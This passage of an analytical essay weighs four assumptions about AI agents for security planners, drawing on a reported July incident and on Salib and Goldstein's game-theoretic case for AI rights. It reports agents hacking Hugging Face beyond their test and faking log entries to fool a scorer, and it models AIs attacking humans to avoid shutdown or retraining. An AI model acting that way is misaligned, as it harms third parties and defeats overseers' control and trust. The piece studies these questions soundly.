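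The forecast's dates still look reasonable. OpenAI's agents kept up their attack for about four days. A three-month campaign would be about 22 times as long, or four and a half doublings, which would take until 2029 at seven or eight months each. This is only a rough check, because the trend measures how long a task would take a skilled person, not how long an attack lasts.

The July attack was not an isolated case. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal tests and hacked companies. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the July attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation entirely by themselves. It may not have been the first to happen, because Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two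 earlier incidents that came to light later, one in May at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and one in June at an Australian government health portal.

However, none of these cases is known to involve an agent that set out to harm people for its own reasons. GTG-1002 and the operator of exploit_agent used AI for their own goals, and OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test. A planner who expected a hostile machine in July would have prepared for sabotage that did not happen. Dubber and Lazar could reply that a military agent would be different, because its task would be to cause damage and it might continue after its owner lost control, but no public case tests that claim.

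### Distrust and enmity

Most of what Dubber and Lazar recommend requires only distrust, which means refusing to rely on a system's good behaviour. Calling the system an enemy means claiming that it aims to harm you, and therefore that anything that weakens it probably helps you. A bank that requires two employees to open its vault distrusts each of them slightly without assuming that either is a robber.

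The difference affects whether a defender can use AI. Wijk and colleagues distrusted GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July attack, but still used it to read the transcripts. If they had considered it an enemy, they would presumably have refused its help, and they could not have read all the transcripts themselves.

Assuming that AI is an enemy also affects how investigators interpret evidence. The log entries that OpenAI's agents faked look like the work of an enemy hiding from human pursuers, but the agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer. An investigator who distrusted the agents without assuming they were enemies would have discarded the false entries and kept an open mind about the motive.

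The choice of assumption matters most when a government decides how to respond. If the government distrusts an agent running in a Chinese data centre, it can ask the owner to stop the agent and then check whether the attacks end. If it considers the agent an enemy force, it may be tempted to attack the data centre, which the owner may take as an act of war. Sometimes "enemy" will be accurate, for example if investigators find that a state ordered an agent to destroy a water system. But that conclusion should rest on evidence about the agent's task, not just its ability to destroy a water system.

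### An opponent whose aims nobody can read

Few people defend the second assumption as a complete doctrine, but parts of it appear in several places. The March 2026 forecast warns that rogue agents could pursue unpredictable objectives, and players in RAND's exercise had to guess the goals of the silent agents.

*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI made the mistake of judging its model's intent only once, at the start of the test, with too little context. An agent can gain new abilities during a long task, and these can create new risks. Alabi would therefore have the company reassess the model's abilities and tools after each change and decide again whether to let the task continue.

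His rule might have prevented the July attack. The warnings OpenAI's staff received in June and early July showed that the agents could do more than the test was meant to allow. A reassessment could have justified stopping the tests without anyone deciding what the agents wanted.

Planners should consider a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but one strays from its task in one run out of 10 and the other in one out of 10,000. In 1,000 runs, a company should expect about 100 incidents from the first model and probably none from the second. A planner who looked only at capabilities would spend the same amount guarding against each.

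Past behaviour can be a poor guide, though. If a model never strays in 1,000 test runs, the true rate could still be 0.3%, because a model with that rate would produce a clean record about 5% of the time:

$$0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. In 30,000 runs, a 0.3% rate would mean about 90 incidents. This calculation assumes that each run is independent. That assumption was badly wrong in July, when the message board drew nearly all of its active agents into the attack. Perhaps few of them would have attacked Hugging Face if they hadn't found the board.

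Outsiders could also partly infer the agents' aims. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer compared the agents to a student breaking into a teacher's house for the answer key. He was right that they were trying to cheat, though slightly wrong about what they hoped to find.

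Planners should therefore weigh an agent's aims according to how much evidence of them they can see. A hospital facing an unknown agent has almost none, so it should prepare mainly for what the agent can do. A provider can read the agent's instructions and often its reasoning, and should use this evidence even though it is sometimes misleading.

### A tool with an owner

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They reject the idea of AI as an opponent and compare it instead to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions adapted.

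Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument about security is that a model often can't determine whether a request is harmful. A marketer and a fraudster could both ask it for the same persuasive email. Training the model to refuse will either block honest users or miss attackers who divide the work into innocent-looking steps. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and patched servers. Five months after their essay appeared, Anthropic caught GTG-1002 dividing its intrusions into innocent-looking steps.

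They expect the same defences to protect against models that act against their developers' wishes. They call the catastrophic version of that danger "speculative", meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. One reason they give is that companies test a system before trusting it with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it a consequential job.

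The July intrusion fits this argument poorly because the harm happened during the test. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of AI's risks arise when it is deployed, but OpenAI had not released the model that most of the agents used. They also predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI's agents were mainly pursuing a test score, and they broke into another company to improve it. Still, the damage was far from catastrophic, so the intrusion alone doesn't refute the claim that a catastrophe is speculative. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their other claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risks by controlling AI systems without first giving them the right goals.

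Others apply the idea of AI as a tool to the question of blame. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that switching off safeguards "is a human decision" and that talk of rogue AI makes the company look less responsible. The mathematician Ann Dooms similarly argues that treating AI as human protects OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident", which refers to failures that complicated systems tend to produce in ordinary use.

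Cools is right about the safeguards but goes too far when he says the model followed specific instructions. Each agent's instructions were to exploit a particular flaw in a test program, and the agents themselves chose Hugging Face as a target. Shea-Blymyer considers this the most autonomous hacking by a language model yet seen, but OpenAI can still be held responsible for it.

A planner who adopted the tool assumption would put more effort into liability, audits and incident reports, all of which depend on attribution. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that safety rules have worked better for self-driving cars than for social media, partly because it is much easier to trace a crash to a faulty product than a social harm to an algorithm. The July attack turned out to be traceable, like a car crash, because OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. But the threat of a lawsuit may do little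 to deter an operator who runs an open-weight model anonymously.

Kapoor and Narayanan address such attackers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They oppose restricting who can obtain capable models, because open-weight models are only months behind the best and governments have no equivalent of enriched uranium to control. They would rather fund resilience, such as AI-assisted security tests for hospitals and schools and rewards for people who report flaws. They point out that programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free for years and became standard tools for defenders.

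Dubber and Lazar agree that code spreads more easily than uranium, but they still want to slow its spread. The disagreement is partly about how much a few months' delay would help. PHP's developers took ten weeks to go from the August reports to an emergency fix, so delaying attackers' access to the same AI models by a few months could have made a real difference. It would have helped much less with the 1.5 million servers running versions that had no fix.

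Those servers also show a weakness in relying on resilience. Organisations take years to adopt new technology, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly. They acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for this. But defenders usually do, so slow adoption could leave hospitals and small councils with old defences against new attacks. Resilience is still worth paying for, but a planner shouldn't assume it will be in place in time.

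### A party that might keep a bargain

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers future AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and have goals their owners don't want. The law treats such a system as property, so its owner can delete or retrain it at will. If the system resisted, the police and courts would help the owner. Salib and Goldstein argue that this gives each side a reason to strike first.

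In this game-theoretic model of the conflict, humans and AIs each either attack the other side or leave it alone. Humans attack by switching the AIs off, retraining them or taking complete control of them. AIs attack by doing anything that would prevent humans from pursuing their own goals. The table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
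|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Whatever the humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same is true for the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

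Threatening to punish the AIs would not deter them, because they already expect humans to switch them off. A peace treaty would fail because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein also examine a right not to be deleted. Suppose this right moves 1,500 from humans to AIs when humans exploit AIs and the AIs obey, so the AIs get 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to rebelling, which would give them 1,000, and the humans prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone.

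This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient. That would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AIs alone and get 3,000, but then the AIs would do better by attacking.

### What contracts are supposed to change

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, but an attack ends all future trade. Each side would earn 5,001 from 1,667 trades, so trading that many times is better than attacking.

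The calculation ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

This is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. If the value falls by 0.05% per trade, the total reaches 5,000 after about 3,580 trades. If it falls by 0.1%, even trading forever is worth only 3,000, so attacking is worth more. The argument therefore holds only if trade is frequent or valuable enough, given how soon either side expects it to end. A model whose maker plans to replace it within months would have little future trade to lose.

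The game must also have no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, neither would have a reason to hold back from attacking after it. Each would then want to attack just before the other did, and the same reasoning would rule out every earlier trade.

Even valuable trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Suppose the AIs think there is a probability $q$ that the humans will attack, and peaceful trade is worth $V$ to them. They should trade only if

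$$(1-q)V > 1000q + 5000(1-q)$$

If trade is worth 5,100, the AIs should attack when they think the chance of a human attack is above about 9%. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a possible equilibrium, but think legal rights would help by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

### Which premises are doubtful

The argument applies only to AIs of moderate power, because one that could defeat humanity easily would have little to fear from attacking. It also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI that can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs may pay a person $30 an hour to maintain its servers, even if it could do the maintenance better. But comparative advantage doesn't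 guarantee people a wage they can live on, because the AI would have no reason to pay $30 if another copy of itself could do the work for $1 an hour.

Another doubtful premise is that "humans" and "AIs" each act as one player. A company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the AI retaliates. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to tell where one AI system ends and another begins, which a court would need to know before it could enforce anything. A contract with one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might not have bound the rest.

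They cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. A 1999 review, for instance, found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is encouraging, but those studies only covered humans.

These rights could also make AIs more dangerous, since an AI could spend its earnings on weapons or on research to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, reproduce or have full privacy. They would make AIs' other rights conditional on not increasing their ability to harm people, and someone would have to check that AIs complied with these limits.

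*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI should permanently own its model and the computers it needs, arguing that a superintelligent AI's main reason to take over is that humans can turn it off. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for a different reason, and OpenAI stopped them by ending their runs, which might have been illegal if the agents had owned their models and computers. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also suggests that a stable legal status could encourage AIs to cooperate, but would still allow people to take them offline temporarily. That seems safer, since a mistaken pause is easy to reverse.

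It also points to a problem with how Salib and Goldstein define an attack. In their game, retraining an AI counts as an attack, as does destroying it, so many ordinary precautions taken out of distrust become hostile acts. An AI that is indifferent to being paused or retrained lacks a reason to fight that it would have in the game. If an AI strongly objects, safety measures themselves may provoke it, and bargaining becomes more attractive. Planners would need evidence about which is true of a particular model.

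A planner who accepted the fourth assumption would start testing whether AI systems respond to offers, and would make sure that people kept their promises to the systems. This approach would have been little use against GTG-1002 or exploit_agent, where planners would have needed to deter or bargain with the human operators. It might have helped in July, because the agents were mostly stuck on tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI could have offered credit to any agent that reported such a task and stopped. Making that offer would have been closer to fixing a badly designed test than to signing a contract, and it would have worked only if the agents believed the offer.
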